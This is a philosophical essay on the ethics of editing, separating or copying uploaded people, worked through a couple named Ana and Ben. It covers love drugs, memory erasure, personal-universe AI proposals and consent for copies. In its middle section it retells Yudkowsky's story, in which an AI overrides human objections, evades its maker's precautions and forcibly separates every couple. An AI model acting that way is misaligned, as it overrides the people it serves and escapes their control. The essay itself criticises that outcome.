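The company could also leave Ben's temper alone and make Ana love him more. This would be *preference editing*, changing what people want by altering their minds directly instead of giving them reasons or experiences. In the closest discussion, *Neuroenhancement of Love and Marriage*, Savulescu and Sandberg (2008) defend giving couples drugs that act on lust, attraction and attachment. Much of their evidence comes from voles. In one experiment, researchers put a hormone receptor gene from prairie voles, which mate for life, into the brains of meadow voles, which don't, and the meadow voles became monogamous. The effect can also be reversed. BioEdge reports that prairie voles split up and look for new partners after an injection that blocks the hormone oxytocin.

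Savulescu and Sandberg argue that couples already alter each other's chemistry. A glass of wine, a massage and marriage therapy all affect the same hormones a love drug would, so they see no moral difference between these and a pill. They also appeal to *marital autonomy*, a couple's freedom to shape their relationship as they see fit. Earp, Sandberg and Savulescu (2012), in *A case for the neuroenhancement of human relationships*, add that modern marriages are fragile largely because people's values, evolved psychology and surroundings don't fit together. Love drugs could change the psychology without changing the values or surroundings.

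The mismatch might be worse for uploads. Savulescu and Sandberg estimate that death ended at least half of our distant ancestors' marriages within fifteen years, so natural selection would hardly have favoured love that lasted much longer. If this speculation is right, a couple who could live on a server for centuries may need more help than any couple has needed.

One objection is that love from a pill isn't authentic. Savulescu and Sandberg answer that love is authentic when it has an "autobiographical anchor", such as shared values or an event that brought the couple together. Love that a drug creates from nothing may lack this anchor, but an old love that a drug revives still has it. They compare reviving love this way to restoring the colours of a classic painting.

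The comparison works if Ana's love has faded for no particular reason, but less well if it has faded because Ben shouts at her, since the edit would then leave the cause in place and stop her from responding to it. Savulescu and Sandberg discuss a similar case, in which Joan takes a drug to tolerate her husband Peter's promiscuity. They think the marriage can still be good if both spouses endorse and enjoy it and Joan flourishes in it, but that the drug only prolongs a bad marriage if Peter keeps her isolated and unhappy. Even in the better version, it seems unfair that Joan takes the drug when Peter is causing the trouble. Similarly, if Ben's temper is making him and Ana unhappy, any edit should be to him.

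Pressure is a more serious problem. Savulescu and Sandberg say that both partners must agree freely, but they admit that the ties of a relationship make it hard to refuse. They reply that the same is true of marriage therapy, and that professionals could supervise the drugs. But they also suggest that parents may have a duty to their children to try to influence love with drugs, and a 2012 Oxford Uehiro Centre blog post is titled *Love and other drugs or why parents should chemically enhance their marriages*. If people come to believe in such a duty, a father who declines the edit will have to justify himself to those who think he cares too little about his daughter. An operator could add to the pressure by charging less to run couples who never argue.

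### Forgetting the quarrel

Deleting the quarrel raises problems that calming Ben doesn't. In *The normativity of memory modification*, Liao and Sandberg (2008) argue that people may generally decide for themselves whether to modify their memories, except when doing so would cause certain kinds of harm to themselves or others, or when they have a duty to keep the memory. Could Ana have a duty to Ben to remember the quarrel?

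Grau's *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind and the Morality of Memory* defends a duty of roughly this kind. In the film, Clementine pays a clinic to erase every memory of her former boyfriend, Joel, who is miserable when he finds out. Grau changes the story so that Joel moves abroad and never learns of it. He thinks Clementine has still harmed Joel, much as friends who ridicule a man behind his back harm him even if he never hears about it. We want other people's picture of us to be accurate, and someone who erases all memory of us misrepresents us, as a slanderer does. Grau thinks Clementine only has to avoid falsifying her own record of the past, and she doesn't have to remember Joel *fondly*.

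Grau says that wiping out all memory of someone shows a disrespect that throwing away keepsakes doesn't. He is replying to the objection that people forget each other all the time, and that Clementine could throw out Joel's letters without wronging him. Driver (2009), in *Memory, desire, and value in Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, is more cautious. She thinks that any harm to the other person must be weighed, but she doesn't want to say that people ought not to erase memories.

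In Grau's case someone forgets a whole person, while Ana would forget only one bad night. But she may still wrong Ben if she alone has the memory deleted. He would go on believing that she forgave him, though she would no longer remember the quarrel, and only he would remember what she said to him. He might never find out, because couples seldom go back over a quarrel they have settled, but he would still have no one who could talk about it with him.

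If the company secretly deletes the quarrel from both their minds, it wrongs them both, much as it would by secretly replacing one of them. The quarrel's effects would also remain. Their daughter may have heard the shouting through the wall. Ben may have started walking round the block because of that night, and he would keep the habit without knowing why he started it. Leuenberger (2022), in *Memory Modification and Authenticity*, observes that we learn from our memories not only who we are but how we came to be that way.

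If Ana and Ben both understand the procedure and both ask for it, neither seems to wrong the other. Grau would still object, because he follows Kant in thinking that people who remove parts of their own minds to feel better treat themselves as mere things. His objection seems too strict for a couple who have tried for years to get past one night and failed, and Grau allows that erasure may sometimes be the lesser of two evils.

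Erasing the memory may not be necessary. Liao, Sandberg and Savulescu, in *Should We Be Erasing Memories?*, distinguish erasing a memory from reducing its emotional strength. With the second method, Ana would still know that Ben shouted at her, but she would no longer flinch when she thought of it. But the method might also remove Ben's shame at having shouted, and then his apology wouldn't mean much. Since Ana and Ben each hurt the other, the company could dull the pain each feels at having been hurt and leave the regret each feels at having hurt the other.

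### Who should change Ben?

If the company removes Ben's temper without asking, both he and Ana may well be happier. But his approval afterwards wouldn't count for much, because the company has altered the mind that gives it. Grau cites Kant's objection that rehabilitating prisoners moulds people into what others think they ought to be, when they have a right to decide this for themselves. This objection is less controversial when applied to a man who is merely bad-tempered than when applied to criminals. *Blessed Are the Forgetful* (2017) quotes another worry, from the philosopher Wartenberg, that once we cede control of our minds to others, we lack the means to regain it. Ben is in this position if the company holds the only copy of his old settings.

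Most of this no longer applies if Ben asks for the edit. He has been ashamed of his temper for years, and he is using the company much as he might use a doctor. He still depends on the company, so he should be able to start with a small change and reverse it without losing his memories of the time in between. The company should also tell him exactly what it will change, because an edit that only blocked the shouting would leave him just as furious and unable to show it.

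Ben could instead change more slowly, with a therapist. Savulescu and Sandberg discuss the objection that drugs are a short cut that takes away the value of effort. They reply that relationships are failing despite therapy and effort, and that no drug will make relationships easy. But each time Ben feels his temper rising and leaves the room, Ana can see him making an effort for her, which he would not need to make if he had been edited to stay calm.

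But Ben will go on shouting at Ana while he learns to stop through his own effort. It would be strange for her to want several more years of that just to make his improvement more admirable. Asking for the edit is also something he can do for her, particularly if therapy hasn't worked. He could combine the edit with his own effort by choosing one that gives him a few more seconds before he loses control, which he would still have to use to stop himself. Either way, he would still owe Ana an apology for the last time he shouted.

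## May people who value each other be separated if each would be happier?

The company could also end the quarrels in Ana and Ben's simulated flat without editing or replacing anyone, by giving each of them a new home and new companions and stopping all contact between them. Suppose very good forecasts show that within a few weeks both would be happier than they have ever been together.

The right against interference gives the company a reason not to separate Ana and Ben without asking them. But that right can be overridden when enough is at stake. It also exists for their sake, so if both would be happier apart, it isn't obvious what the right protects.

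### The AI that ended every marriage

Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story "Failed Utopia #4-2" (2009) is about a separation like this. Stephen Grass, who is happily married, wakes up in a stone cell. A fingertip he lost long ago has grown back, and his wedding ring is gone. The most beautiful woman he has ever met is there with him, and she tells him that she is a conscious person, born five minutes ago.

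A withered figure appears and explains that it is an AI whose maker wanted people to be happy. He made it unwilling to lie or to tamper with anyone's mind, and gave it a list of 107 precautions. The AI has concluded that men and women can make each other only somewhat happy, and that only altering their minds would change this. So it has moved all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere far away, and has created new partners for both. It has also stopped Stephen's body from ageing and made lethal violence impossible. His wife Helen and daughter Lisa are well, but he won't be able to reach them for decades.

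Stephen says he doesn't want this. The AI replies that it can predict all his arguments, and that his objecting isn't on its list of prohibitions. It knows he would never willingly break his promises to Helen, so it is breaking up the marriage for him. It expects people to be considerably happier starting in about a week. As a precaution, it was built to shut down once ninety per cent of humanity has asked for its death. That happens minutes later, but the separation stays in place.

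The story avoids several of the problems with replacing Ben. Stephen's new companion is conscious, nobody pretends that she is Helen, and the AI has not altered his mind. Creating a person to give her to someone is still a problem, but Stephen would object to losing his family even if he were alone on the planet.

### Readers who liked it

Many readers who commented on the story thought the result was good. One called it an "epic improvement" on the present, and another asked how much a few decades apart would matter. Yudkowsky found these reactions a bit shocking and wondered whether people were trying too hard to be contrarian. But he said he would probably press a button that swapped our world for the story's, because people are dying now and the swap would give us time to build a better AI.

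His answer suggests why the readers' approval is hard to interpret. The AI both stops ageing and breaks up families, and someone who would accept the separation in order to stay young may not think the separation itself is good. To judge the separation alone, we would have to compare Mars with an Earth where people also stay young and Stephen still lives with Helen. One commenter suggested the word "mehtopia" for a future that is much better than our world but much worse than it could be.

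A later commenter called the result a huge Kaldor–Hicks improvement, economists' term for a change whose winners gain enough to compensate the losers in principle. Here most people are both winners and losers, and it is hard to say what would compensate Stephen for missing decades of Lisa's life. The AI's reasoning is about romance, so it doesn't explain why a daughter is better off without her father. One woman wrote that in a few decades she would be in her fifties or sixties and expected to still miss her dad, whatever partner the AI had made for her.

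Five years after the story appeared, another reader argued that Stephen and Helen should accept the situation because, if each cares enough about the other's happiness, each will be glad that the other is happier. The reader didn't think this made the story's world a success, and accepted that Stephen and Helen might grieve, be angry and still want to get back together. But the reader thought that people who care enough about others' happiness should not be horrified that everyone will be happier.

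In the discussion that followed, someone proposed a variant in which the new partners are real people. The AI works out that everyone would be happier with someone else who already exists, so it breaks up every couple, forms new ones and puts former partners on different planets. In Ana and Ben's case, the company would move Ana in with Marco and Ben in with Ruth, two other uploads with their own pasts and faults. This change removes any distaste we feel for made-to-order lovers, but the separation still seems wrong. So we need a reply to the argument from the other spouse's happiness that works even when the new partners are ordinary people.

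### What would a loving spouse prefer?

A small model helps here. Suppose that how much Ana likes an outcome is the sum of three things:

U = own welfare + *a* × partner's welfare + *r* if they are together

Welfare here means how happy someone's life is. The number *a* is the weight Ana gives to Ben's happiness compared with her own. The number *r* is the value she places on being with Ben, beyond any happiness it brings to either of them. Ben's preferences have the same form.

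Let each of them have a welfare of 5 together and 8 apart, with *a* = 0.5 and *r* = 6. Then, for each of them:

- Together: 5 + (0.5 × 5) + 6 = 13.5
- Apart: 8 + (0.5 × 8) = 12

Both prefer to stay, although both would be happier apart and know it.

To see when this happens, call the rise in each person's welfare the *gain*, which is 3 here. By leaving, Ana gets her own gain, plus *a* times Ben's gain, and gives up *r*. So she prefers to stay only if

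*r* > (1 + *a*) × gain

With these numbers, *r* has to be more than 4.5. If we keep *r* at 6 and let Ana care more or less about Ben's happiness, we get:

| Weight on partner's happiness (*a*) | Together | Apart | Ana prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 8 | to stay |
| 0.5 | 13.5 | 12 | to stay |
| 1 | 16 | 16 | neither |
| 1.5 | 18.5 | 20 | to leave |

Concern for a spouse's happiness counts in favour of the separation. If love were only this concern, the most devoted couples would be the easiest to separate. Only *r*, the value Ana places on the relationship itself, gives her a reason to stay.

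The result depends on both of them gaining. If Ana would gain 3 from leaving but Ben would lose 4, her concern for him gives her a reason to stay. The result also depends on what Ana wants for Ben. She may want him to have what he wants, including their marriage, and not only to be happy. If she gives his *r* the same weight as his happiness, staying together is worth 16.5 to her rather than 13.5. The condition becomes *r* > gain, no matter how much she cares about him. This seems closer to how people love each other. If a wife knew her husband wanted to stay but agreed to part for the sake of his happiness, he could reasonably say that she hadn't taken him seriously.

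Many people give relationships great weight. *Characterising utopia* (2020), a blog essay, observes that transhumanists tend to imagine improving individuals' happiness, lifespan and intelligence, yet most people put their relationships first when asked what makes their lives meaningful. A sceptic may still think that *r* is a kind of superstition, since it makes Ana stay in a marriage that leaves both her and Ben less happy. That people value relationships doesn't show that they are right to, but Scheffler and Kolodny both argue that a shared history can be a good reason to. And *r* doesn't commit Ana to staying however much happiness they give up. She would leave if she and Ben would each gain 10 by parting, because *r* would have to be more than 15 to keep her in the marriage.

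Someone could also deny that Ana would be better off apart from Ben. On one theory of wellbeing, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. If that is right, *r* is part of Ana's wellbeing, but the company has measured only her happiness. Its forecasts may be accurate and still not show that the separation would be good for her.

The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure *r*. The model also leaves out everyone except Ana and Ben. If moving away from Ben would end Ana's daily contact with her daughter, Eva, we should add another term for Eva, which weakens the case for moving. But under the model the company's plan looks odd, because the company needs to force a separation only if at least one of them, knowing the facts, still wants to stay. If Ben's *r* were only 2, for example, he would prefer to leave, and he could tell Ana so himself. If they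 don't know the facts, the company can show them the forecasts.

### Happy afterwards

The company could use preference editing to set *r* to zero for both of them. Staying together would then be worth 7.5 to each, while parting would still be worth 12. They would therefore ask to be separated, and the company could say it only did what they wanted.

But it could just as easily have raised *r* to 20. Ana and Ben would then have stayed in the flat, with the same temper and quarrels, and each would have valued the outcome at 27.5. If satisfaction afterwards justified an edit, it would justify either of these edits, which lead to opposite results. It would also justify making a frightened wife devoted to the man who frightens her.

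The AI in Yudkowsky's story may get the same result as editing people, without editing anyone, by changing their surroundings and waiting. One reader found this the most horrifying part, because by the time the men and women had rebuilt enough technology to reach each other, they would be too happy to want to. Stephen might try to stay unhappy out of loyalty, but the reader doubted that anyone could keep that up for twenty years. Parents use the same method when they send a daughter abroad so that she will forget a boyfriend they consider unsuitable. It is good that people can recover from losing someone, but parents who arranged the loss because they expected their daughter to recover can't treat her recovery as permission.

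Still, Stephen may be sincerely happy in ten years and say that he wouldn't go back. The title of a 2009 paper by the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, is a good name for concluding from this that the AI did the right thing. This reasoning is sensible when people are deciding whether to go to the dentist, but it works less well when the choice creates something that they will later love. Harman's *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015) discusses the worry that parents are unreliable witnesses about whether to have children. They are reasonably glad that their own children exist, but they may mistake this gladness for evidence about the choice.

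Suppose the company separates Ana and Ben, and ten years later Ben has a child with Ruth. He can hardly wish the separation had never happened, because then the child wouldn't exist. That shows he loves the child, but not whether the company should have separated him from Ana.

If the company had left them alone, Ana and Ben might also have looked back on thirty years of marriage and been glad that nobody had parted them. Anyone who appeals to how people will feel later has to consider both futures, and people may be content in either. Similarly, one reader of the story didn't think he would accept better friends on condition that he never saw his present ones again. But if someone forced the exchange on him, he thought he might not mind it so much a year later.

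Later approval counts for something when people have learned something. Another reader pointed out that we often come to endorse things we would have refused beforehand because we were biased, badly informed or immature, like a child who thinks that girls have cooties. If Ana refused to move because she expected to be lonely, and then she wasn't, she was wrong. But in the model, she already knows that she would be happier. She stops caring about being with Ben after the move, but not because she has learned anything.

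The company wouldn't need to use force even if, as it may reply, Ana can't really know what the other life is like until she has lived it. Harman argues that even if nobody can imagine parenthood in advance, a woman can decide rationally whether to become a mother by relying on what others tell her about its value. Ana could talk to uploads who have left their spouses, allowing for their tendency to be glad about whatever they found afterwards.

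If the company has separated a couple by force, it should reconnect them quickly. After a week, Ben can go home to Ana, and Ruth loses only a new flatmate. But after ten years, going home may mean leaving Ruth and the child, neither of whom did anything wrong. By then the company may have no good way to undo what it did, but it still owes Ana and Ben an apology and a phone line to each other.

### A universe for each person

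The AI in the story makes one world for all the men and one for all the women. Some people have proposed a world for each person. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Personal Universes*, presents the idea as a way round a problem in AI safety. To make a powerful AI act on human values, he says, designers have to find out what each person values, combine those values in a way everyone can accept, and build a system that acts on the result. He expects the second step to be the hardest and perhaps impossible, because people want incompatible things and any compromise will sacrifice somebody's interests.

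His solution is to give each person an *individual simulated universe*, which a superintelligent AI continually adjusts to fit that person's values, so that different people's values need not be combined. The universe needn't be pleasant or fair. Its owner can be a king or a slave, and can have danger and hardship if she wants them. She could live there as an upload, or keep her biological body and let robots look after it. She could undo her mistakes. The other inhabitants could be "philosophical zombies", which behave like people but have no experiences.

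Yampolskiy thinks it is probably desirable for users to "forget" that they are in a simulation, so that they don't suffer from feeling that nothing outside their own mind is real. He also suggests that people could visit one another's universes, and that two or more could share one if they agreed on a set of values. A shared universe would suit each of them slightly less well, so he wants them to have a "divorce" option. He concludes that the approach is "strictly superior for all possible agents" except those who value making the world suit others less.

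He intends the exception for people with hostile wishes, whom he treats as a security problem. Ana isn't hostile to anyone, but the claim is false of her too. She wants to live with Ben and wants him to have a good life. She and Ben might each have a welfare of 8 in universes of their own, but an unconscious copy of Ben wouldn't give her any part of *r*. She would value that arrangement at 12 and a shared flat at 13.5. Forgetting that she is in a simulation wouldn't change this, just as it wouldn't in the experience machine.

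Yampolskiy could rightly answer that Ana and Ben are free to share a universe, but someone would then have to combine their values, which the proposal was supposed to avoid. Combining two people's values is much easier than combining those of eight billion, and couples do it every day. But Ana also wants to see her brother, who has a wife, who has parents. Enough ties like these would connect most of humanity, though most people still wouldn't share a household. Separate universes might settle disputes about what music to play in the kitchen, but not about whether Eva spends her summer with Ana or Ben.

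A user who has forgotten that she is in a simulation can't visit anyone, ask for a "divorce" or notice that her husband is missing. Yampolskiy mentions that users could rate their universe from outside while watching a recording of themselves in it, which might help if the AI woke them often enough. Otherwise, Ana, who promised to nurse Ben through his last illness, could sit up every night with a character who feels nothing while the real Ben dies in another universe, holding the hand of an imitation of her. She would have broken her promise without knowing it, even though, as far as either of them could tell, both universes might fit their owners' values perfectly.

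### Is made-to-order company better?

Roko's *The ELYSIUM Proposal* (2024) is a similar plan. The name stands for "Extrapolated voLitions Yielding Separate Individualized Utopias for Mankind". An extrapolated volition is roughly what somebody would want if they knew more and had thought more clearly. Each person would control a separate place, subject to some basic rules, such as a ban on unwanted torture. Roko concedes that preferences about the whole universe are a difficulty, but thinks they are weaker in practice than the wish to have "your own volcano lair".

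This leaves out preferences like Ana's. She doesn't care how strangers arrange the universe, but she wants to be with Ben, who has his own place to live. Even an extravagant home is no use to her without him. We can separate people's homes so that they don't overlap, but we can't divide a marriage that way because two people share it.

One commenter on the proposal doubts that this will matter, because anyone with access to superintelligent AI would rather have people "made bespoke for them" than spend long periods with humans from before its arrival. The commenter gives no evidence for this. It may well be true of colleagues and neighbours, whom most people didn't choose, but it seems less likely to be true of spouses and children, and the woman who expected to go on missing her dad disagrees. Even if the prediction is right, it doesn't justify separating anyone. If Ana would rather live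 with bespoke people, the company can offer them to her and she will accept.

The bespoke people may have views as well. Roko imagines a "loser nerd" whose simulated lovers have no purpose in life but him. They consent, but their world isn't the best one for them, which Roko thinks is arguably a kind of harm. Banning their creation would also have a drawback, since they might have enjoyed their lives. Roko doesn't find a clear boundary but suggests informed consent, perhaps with a check on how much of their existence is miserable.

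An operator could avoid the question by giving Ana companions who aren't conscious. Ramiro (2022), in *A "Solipsistic" Repugnant Conclusion*, a forum post, shows where this could lead. The name comes from Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", that a big enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very happy people. Ramiro's version goes in the other direction and ends up with one person. It rests on these premises:

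1. A faithful simulation of someone is worth as much as the original.
2. Simulating an experience takes a tiny fraction of the energy that it takes in our world.
3. A computer can cheaply imitate how other people would respond to someone, without simulating their minds, and she will never notice.
4. The best world is the one that contains the most happiness in total.
5. It is cheaper to simulate one person than two.
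6. It is possible and desirable to create minds that don't tire of their pleasures.

It follows that anyone with a solar system's worth of computing power should use it to simulate one very happy person for as long as possible, surrounded by unconscious imitations of everyone else. If people may also favour themselves, whoever builds the computer may choose to be that person.

Ramiro finds this outcome morally catastrophic and doubts some of the premises, particularly the fifth. He tentatively thinks the problem is unfairness. If anyone could be the one happy person, people would compete for that position and might cut corners on safety or go to war, so they have good reason to agree in advance to share. He then imagines giving everybody alive such a simulation, in which only they are conscious. Nobody would have to fight over that or get less than anyone else, but he still doesn't like it,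 and suspects that variety matters too.

In this last version, everyone gets something very close to an individual simulated universe. Something besides variety seems to be missing, since each universe could be as varied as its owner liked and no two need be the same. The problem is more likely to be the fourth premise, which counts only happy experiences. In the model, this means *r* is zero for everybody. When Ana tells a joke in such a world, her enjoyment counts in full even though nobody hears the joke.

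The fifth premise also gives us reason to be wary of operators. If imitating Ben costs less than running him, a company short of money has a motive to believe that Ana would be just as happy with the imitation.

### What separate worlds would be good for

Still, there are good reasons to give people worlds of their own. Yampolskiy quotes the writer Faggella's point that one person's complete freedom in a shared physical world threatens everyone else's. For example, Ana can't have silence if her neighbour plays the drums. Roko adds that most human conflicts come from living close together, that very isolated people need little policing, and that hardly anyone pursues a vendetta against a stranger on another continent. People with worlds of their own might need fewer rules, and there would be fewer conflicts for those rules to settle.

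Separate worlds would also make it easier to escape bad company. A woman who leaves a violent husband today may lose her home and most of her friends, and he may follow her. If she were an upload with a world that he couldn't enter, she could take the house with her and invite her friends. Roko proposes a "cosmic block" that would protect her more than any court can, by stopping people she chooses from knowing about her at all, except through tests for things like torture.

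A block could go too far, though. At one point Roko takes it to mean that the blocked person loses his memories of the person who blocked him. A critic, Thomas Cederborg, replies that this would also delete people's memories of every conversation they had about someone who had blocked them, so two friends might no longer know why they had once nearly stopped speaking. If Ana leaves Ben after twenty years together, she may refuse his calls for the rest of her life, but she may not have his memories of those years erased, because they are his too.

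For couples who get on reasonably well, the freedom to visit may be the most useful part. Ana could have a quiet house by the sea, Ben could have a flat where he can be as loud as he likes, and they could spend their evenings together. Suppose this gives each of them a welfare of 7 and keeps 5 of the 6 points of *r*. Each would then value the arrangement at 7 + 3.5 + 5 = 15.5, more than living together (13.5) or parting (12). Some married couples already keep separate homes for similar reasons. A forecast that compares only the shared flat with a complete break will leave out this arrangement, even if it is right about both.

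### Forced, default and chosen separation

The company could bring about the same separation in three ways. It could move Ana and Ben apart without asking them. It could make separation the default by starting every new upload in a world of their own, with unconscious companions, and connecting them to real people only on request. Or it could let Ana and Ben choose whether to separate.

Yudkowsky's AI forces people apart, and expected happiness is a poor excuse for that. Ana and Ben know the facts and want to stay together, and each is entitled to decide whether some extra happiness is worth losing the other. It would be different if one of them were in danger. To protect a wife, an operator may cut the line to a husband who is about to hurt her, as the police may remove him from the house, but she could have the line back when she was safe.

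A default can do nearly as much damage as force, because many people stick with whatever they have, as most of the Californian electricity customers did. A new upload is also likely to be disoriented, and her unconscious companions may be so pleasant that she keeps putting off the request. If the company has made her forget that she is in a simulation, she can't make the request at all, so the default is forced on her.

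The company has to start Ana running somewhere, so it needs a default. It should start her where she can reach the people she was in touch with before the scan, and let her cut off anyone she wants to. An upload with nobody left to call, like Carla, might instead begin with introductions to other uploads. This favours existing relationships, but Ana and Ben chose theirs and would have no say in a default set by the company.

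Ana and Ben may also choose to part, or one of them may choose to leave, just to be happier. They should know what they are choosing, and a trial month apart would help, as long as they can still talk. If the company cuts off all contact, it may change their preferences rather than learn what they are.

Children need more help with this than adults. If Eva grows up in a world the company has fitted to Ana, she may not know there is anywhere else to live. Roko cites Scott Alexander's essay about an archipelago of self-governing communities, in which a central government sends a teacher to every child. The teacher describes the other communities and tells the child whom to ask if she wants to leave. A teacher like that could also tell Eva how to reach her father.

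## Whose consent is needed, and who may refuse?

A marriage needs both partners' consent to continue, so either can end it. Suppose Ana and Ben are married and share a flat on a company's server. If both want to stay, the company may not separate them just because they would be happier apart. If Ben wants to leave, he may, however much Ana wants him to stay. Her attachment to him is the same in both cases, so it can seem odd that it restricts the company but not Ben.

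### Why Ana can't make Ben stay

Ana's claim against the company is that it should not interfere with something she and Ben are doing together. To keep Ben in the flat, she would need a claim to his evenings and his affection, and nobody has that kind of claim on another adult. Having the company lock him in also wouldn't give her what she wants, which is a husband who would rather be with her than elsewhere.

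Ben's leaving may hurt his wife as much as the company's interference would. But the right against interference protects a couple's judgement from outsiders, and Ben's judgement counts as much as hers. He still owes her an explanation in person and his share of their debts, and he must still look after his daughter.

An upload's freedom to leave depends on the operator, which makes it easier to lose. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) borrows a definition of vulnerability from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. One person is vulnerable to another if she lacks something she needs to flourish, only he can provide it, and he can withhold it at his discretion. Ana is vulnerable to Ben because nobody else can give her his company. Chomanski agrees that such ties give life meaning, but thinks emulated people are vulnerable in a different way. We don't usually need our lovers to stay alive,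 and we choose to depend on them, whereas an emulation depends on its creators for its existence and had no say in being created.

Ana agreed to her scan, so Chomanski's point about choice applies less to her. But she agreed once to a dependence she can't now end, which is not much like being married. If Ben needs the company's permission to move out, Ana can't learn much about what he wants from the fact that he stays. The company should therefore let either of them move to another flat or to another operator.

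Ben might try to give up this freedom. Bostrom and Shulman list the stable adoption of promises among the possible benefits of modifying minds directly, so Ben could offer, as an anniversary present, to have the company edit him so that he never wants to leave. They also warn that people may fail to foresee the drawbacks of such a change and then be unwilling to reverse it, because their new motives would lead them to keep it. If the marriage went bad, the edit would make it harder for Ben to notice. Ana would lose something too, because his staying would no longer mean anything. A temporary edit to help him get over an infatuation with a colleague seems much less worrying.

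### Do hostile preferences count too?

If the company has to respect Ana's wishes about Ben, it may have to respect everybody's wishes about everybody else. Thomas Cederborg raises this as an objection to ELYSIUM, Roko's plan to give each person a separate utopia. Each person's interests would be represented by an AI, and Cederborg points out that these include what the person wants to happen to others. He imagines a believer who doesn't want to hurt anyone, but cares a great deal that an ethical AI built his world, and thinks an ethical AI must punish heretics. Steve is a heretic, so the believer's AI looks for a way to punish him. Steve had no say in whether a powerful AI would adopt preferences about him, and his only protection is a set of rules written by people much less clever than the AI.

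Roko replies that the believer's AI shouldn't be allowed to want anything for Steve, or even to know that he exists. That rule would help Steve, but if it applied to everyone, Ana's AI couldn't act on her wish to be with Ben.

Roko also suggests letting anyone stop a computation by giving up as many resources as it uses, with both amounts then destroyed. Cederborg answers that ten people with modest needs could use this to kill nine people they disliked, with almost no loss to themselves. If everyone has 100 units of computing power and each of the ten can live comfortably on 10, together they have 900 units to spare, exactly enough to shut down nine people with 100 units each.

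Mutual valuation looks like a better filter. If we counted people's preferences about each other only when they value each other, Ana's and Ben's preferences would count. The believer's would not, because Steve has no relationship with him. Nor would those of Dan, the former colleague whose love Ana never returned.

But this filter excludes too much. It leaves out a father's wishes about his small child, and a son's wishes about a mother whose dementia is so advanced that she no longer values their relationship. An operator who wants to separate either pair should have to take those wishes seriously. The filter also lets in some of the hostility it was supposed to keep out. The believer could be Steve's father. They might love each other, and the father might still want an AI to punish heretics, especially Steve, because he is worried about his son's soul.

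We should therefore look at what someone wants others to do. Ana wants the company to keep open a line that Ben also wants open, while Steve's father wants an AI to do something to Steve that Steve refuses. Loving another adult can give someone a claim that outsiders not interfere with what both of them want, but not a claim that outsiders act on the other person against that person's will. For a small child or a patient who can't decide, we have to ask what is good for them instead. How much two people value each other still affects how much protection their relationship deserves, since cutting someone off from a husband is worse than cutting them off from a chess partner.

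Cederborg suggests giving each person influence over which preferences about her a powerful AI adopts. He argues that everyone could have this influence without contradiction, because it is over what AIs want and not over what happens. Steve could then stop the believer's AI from wanting to punish him. But if Ben had emptied Ana's bank account, he could presumably use the same influence to discourage her AI from wanting the money back. Cederborg could reply that Ana's claim to her money doesn't come from her preferences about Ben, but then we also need an account of such claims.

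### A copy of Ben who stays

Ben leaves Ana and moves to another company's server. Ana is miserable and asks her own company, which still has Ben's old backups, for a conscious copy of him who will stay.

An exact copy made on the day Ben left would want to leave too. The company could edit that copy until he wanted to stay. Or it could start a copy from last spring's backup, which we'll call Spring Ben, made before Ben had begun to think about leaving.

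Making either copy without Ben's consent would wrong him. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that we could ban attempts to simulate any living person without their consent. Ben has good reason to want such a ban, because the copy would know everything he never told Ana, and she could ask it. Anders Sandberg says in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that copies would know privileged things about each other, making them obvious witnesses in a trial.

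The company couldn't avoid this by deleting the backups and rebuilding Ben from his public behaviour. Bostrom and Shulman think that an AI that could build a detailed and accurate model of somebody's inner thoughts in this way might violate their privacy merely by thinking. Ana's mental model of Ben is different because she got it by living with him, it is full of gaps, and it isn't a person.

Ben might agree to the copy, out of guilt or because he thinks it is a gentle way to leave, and then making it wouldn't wrong him. If he had died instead of leaving, a ban that covers only living people wouldn't protect him. Bostrom and Shulman say it is at least arguable that we can benefit the dead by carrying out their wishes or even by making replicas of them. If so, we can presumably also wrong a dead man by making a copy he had refused to allow.

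Even with Ben's permission, the company has to consider what it is doing to Spring Ben. He wakes up believing he is happily married, then learns that another man has his job and savings and has left his wife. Bostrom and Shulman don't think it is generally wrong to design a mind with particular motives. They want AIs that can evaluate their own creation to be likely to approve of being created, and they think we should avoid making minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve. Spring Ben may well approve, because he loves Ana. Whether he will be miserable depends partly on what else he has in his life.

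If Ana pays for the computer that runs Spring Ben, he has to consider who will pay for it before he can leave her. Chomanski argues that emulated people need real exit options. He proposes that they earn an income and buy protection from competing agencies, which they could drop if the service was bad. Ben still holds the savings, so Spring Ben has none. The company that starts him should pay for his computing until he can support himself, whether or not he stays with Ana.

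*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also proposes minimum standards for sentient digital minds, such as being able to express their interests freely, refuse tasks for good reasons and say that they want to leave their circumstances. If Spring Ben can do all of this, he may discover the same thing about the marriage in the autumn that Ben did, and leave as well.

Ana could then ask for another. Or the company could save time by starting a hundred Spring Bens in a hundred flats, each with a copy of Ana, and keeping whichever Ben is still happily at home at Christmas. The company would have obtained his consent by discarding every Ben who refused, even though nobody edits him and he stays every day because he wants to. Bostrom and Shulman have a related worry about work, where demand for compliance could lead one unusually compliant person to copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass,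 even if each member might agree to the job.

Editing the copy is worse, because we can then learn so little from what he says. Cederborg gives an extreme example. As he reads Roko's proposal, created minds must enthusiastically consent to their creation, and nobody may torture them. The believer's AI obeys both rules but creates a version of Steve, as he might have become in other circumstances, who thinks he has a moral duty to exist and suffers horribly for reasons entirely inside his own mind. Steve, who considers this person a version of himself, is horrified. An edited Ben might likewise be sure that he ought to stay, and be miserable about it.

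Whether the company wrongs Ana depends on what it tells her. If it says that Ben has come back, she will forgive the copy for leaving her, though the copy never left, and she will wrongly believe that Ben chose her twice. If she knows that Spring Ben is a copy, nobody has deceived her, but she has taken on an obligation to him because he exists at her request. David Archard ties parents' obligations to having caused a child to exist. On that view, she should make sure that Spring Ben has a decent life even if they don't get on.

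Ana might do better with an actor playing Ben. Bostrom and Shulman would allow well-off digital actors to play characters who suffer, as human actors do, so an actor could presumably play Ben for an evening and then return to his own life. They make an exception for "method acting" that creates a suffering character inside the actor's mind. An actor who plays Ben convincingly enough to comfort Ana might risk creating such a character.

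### Can Ben sign for his copy?

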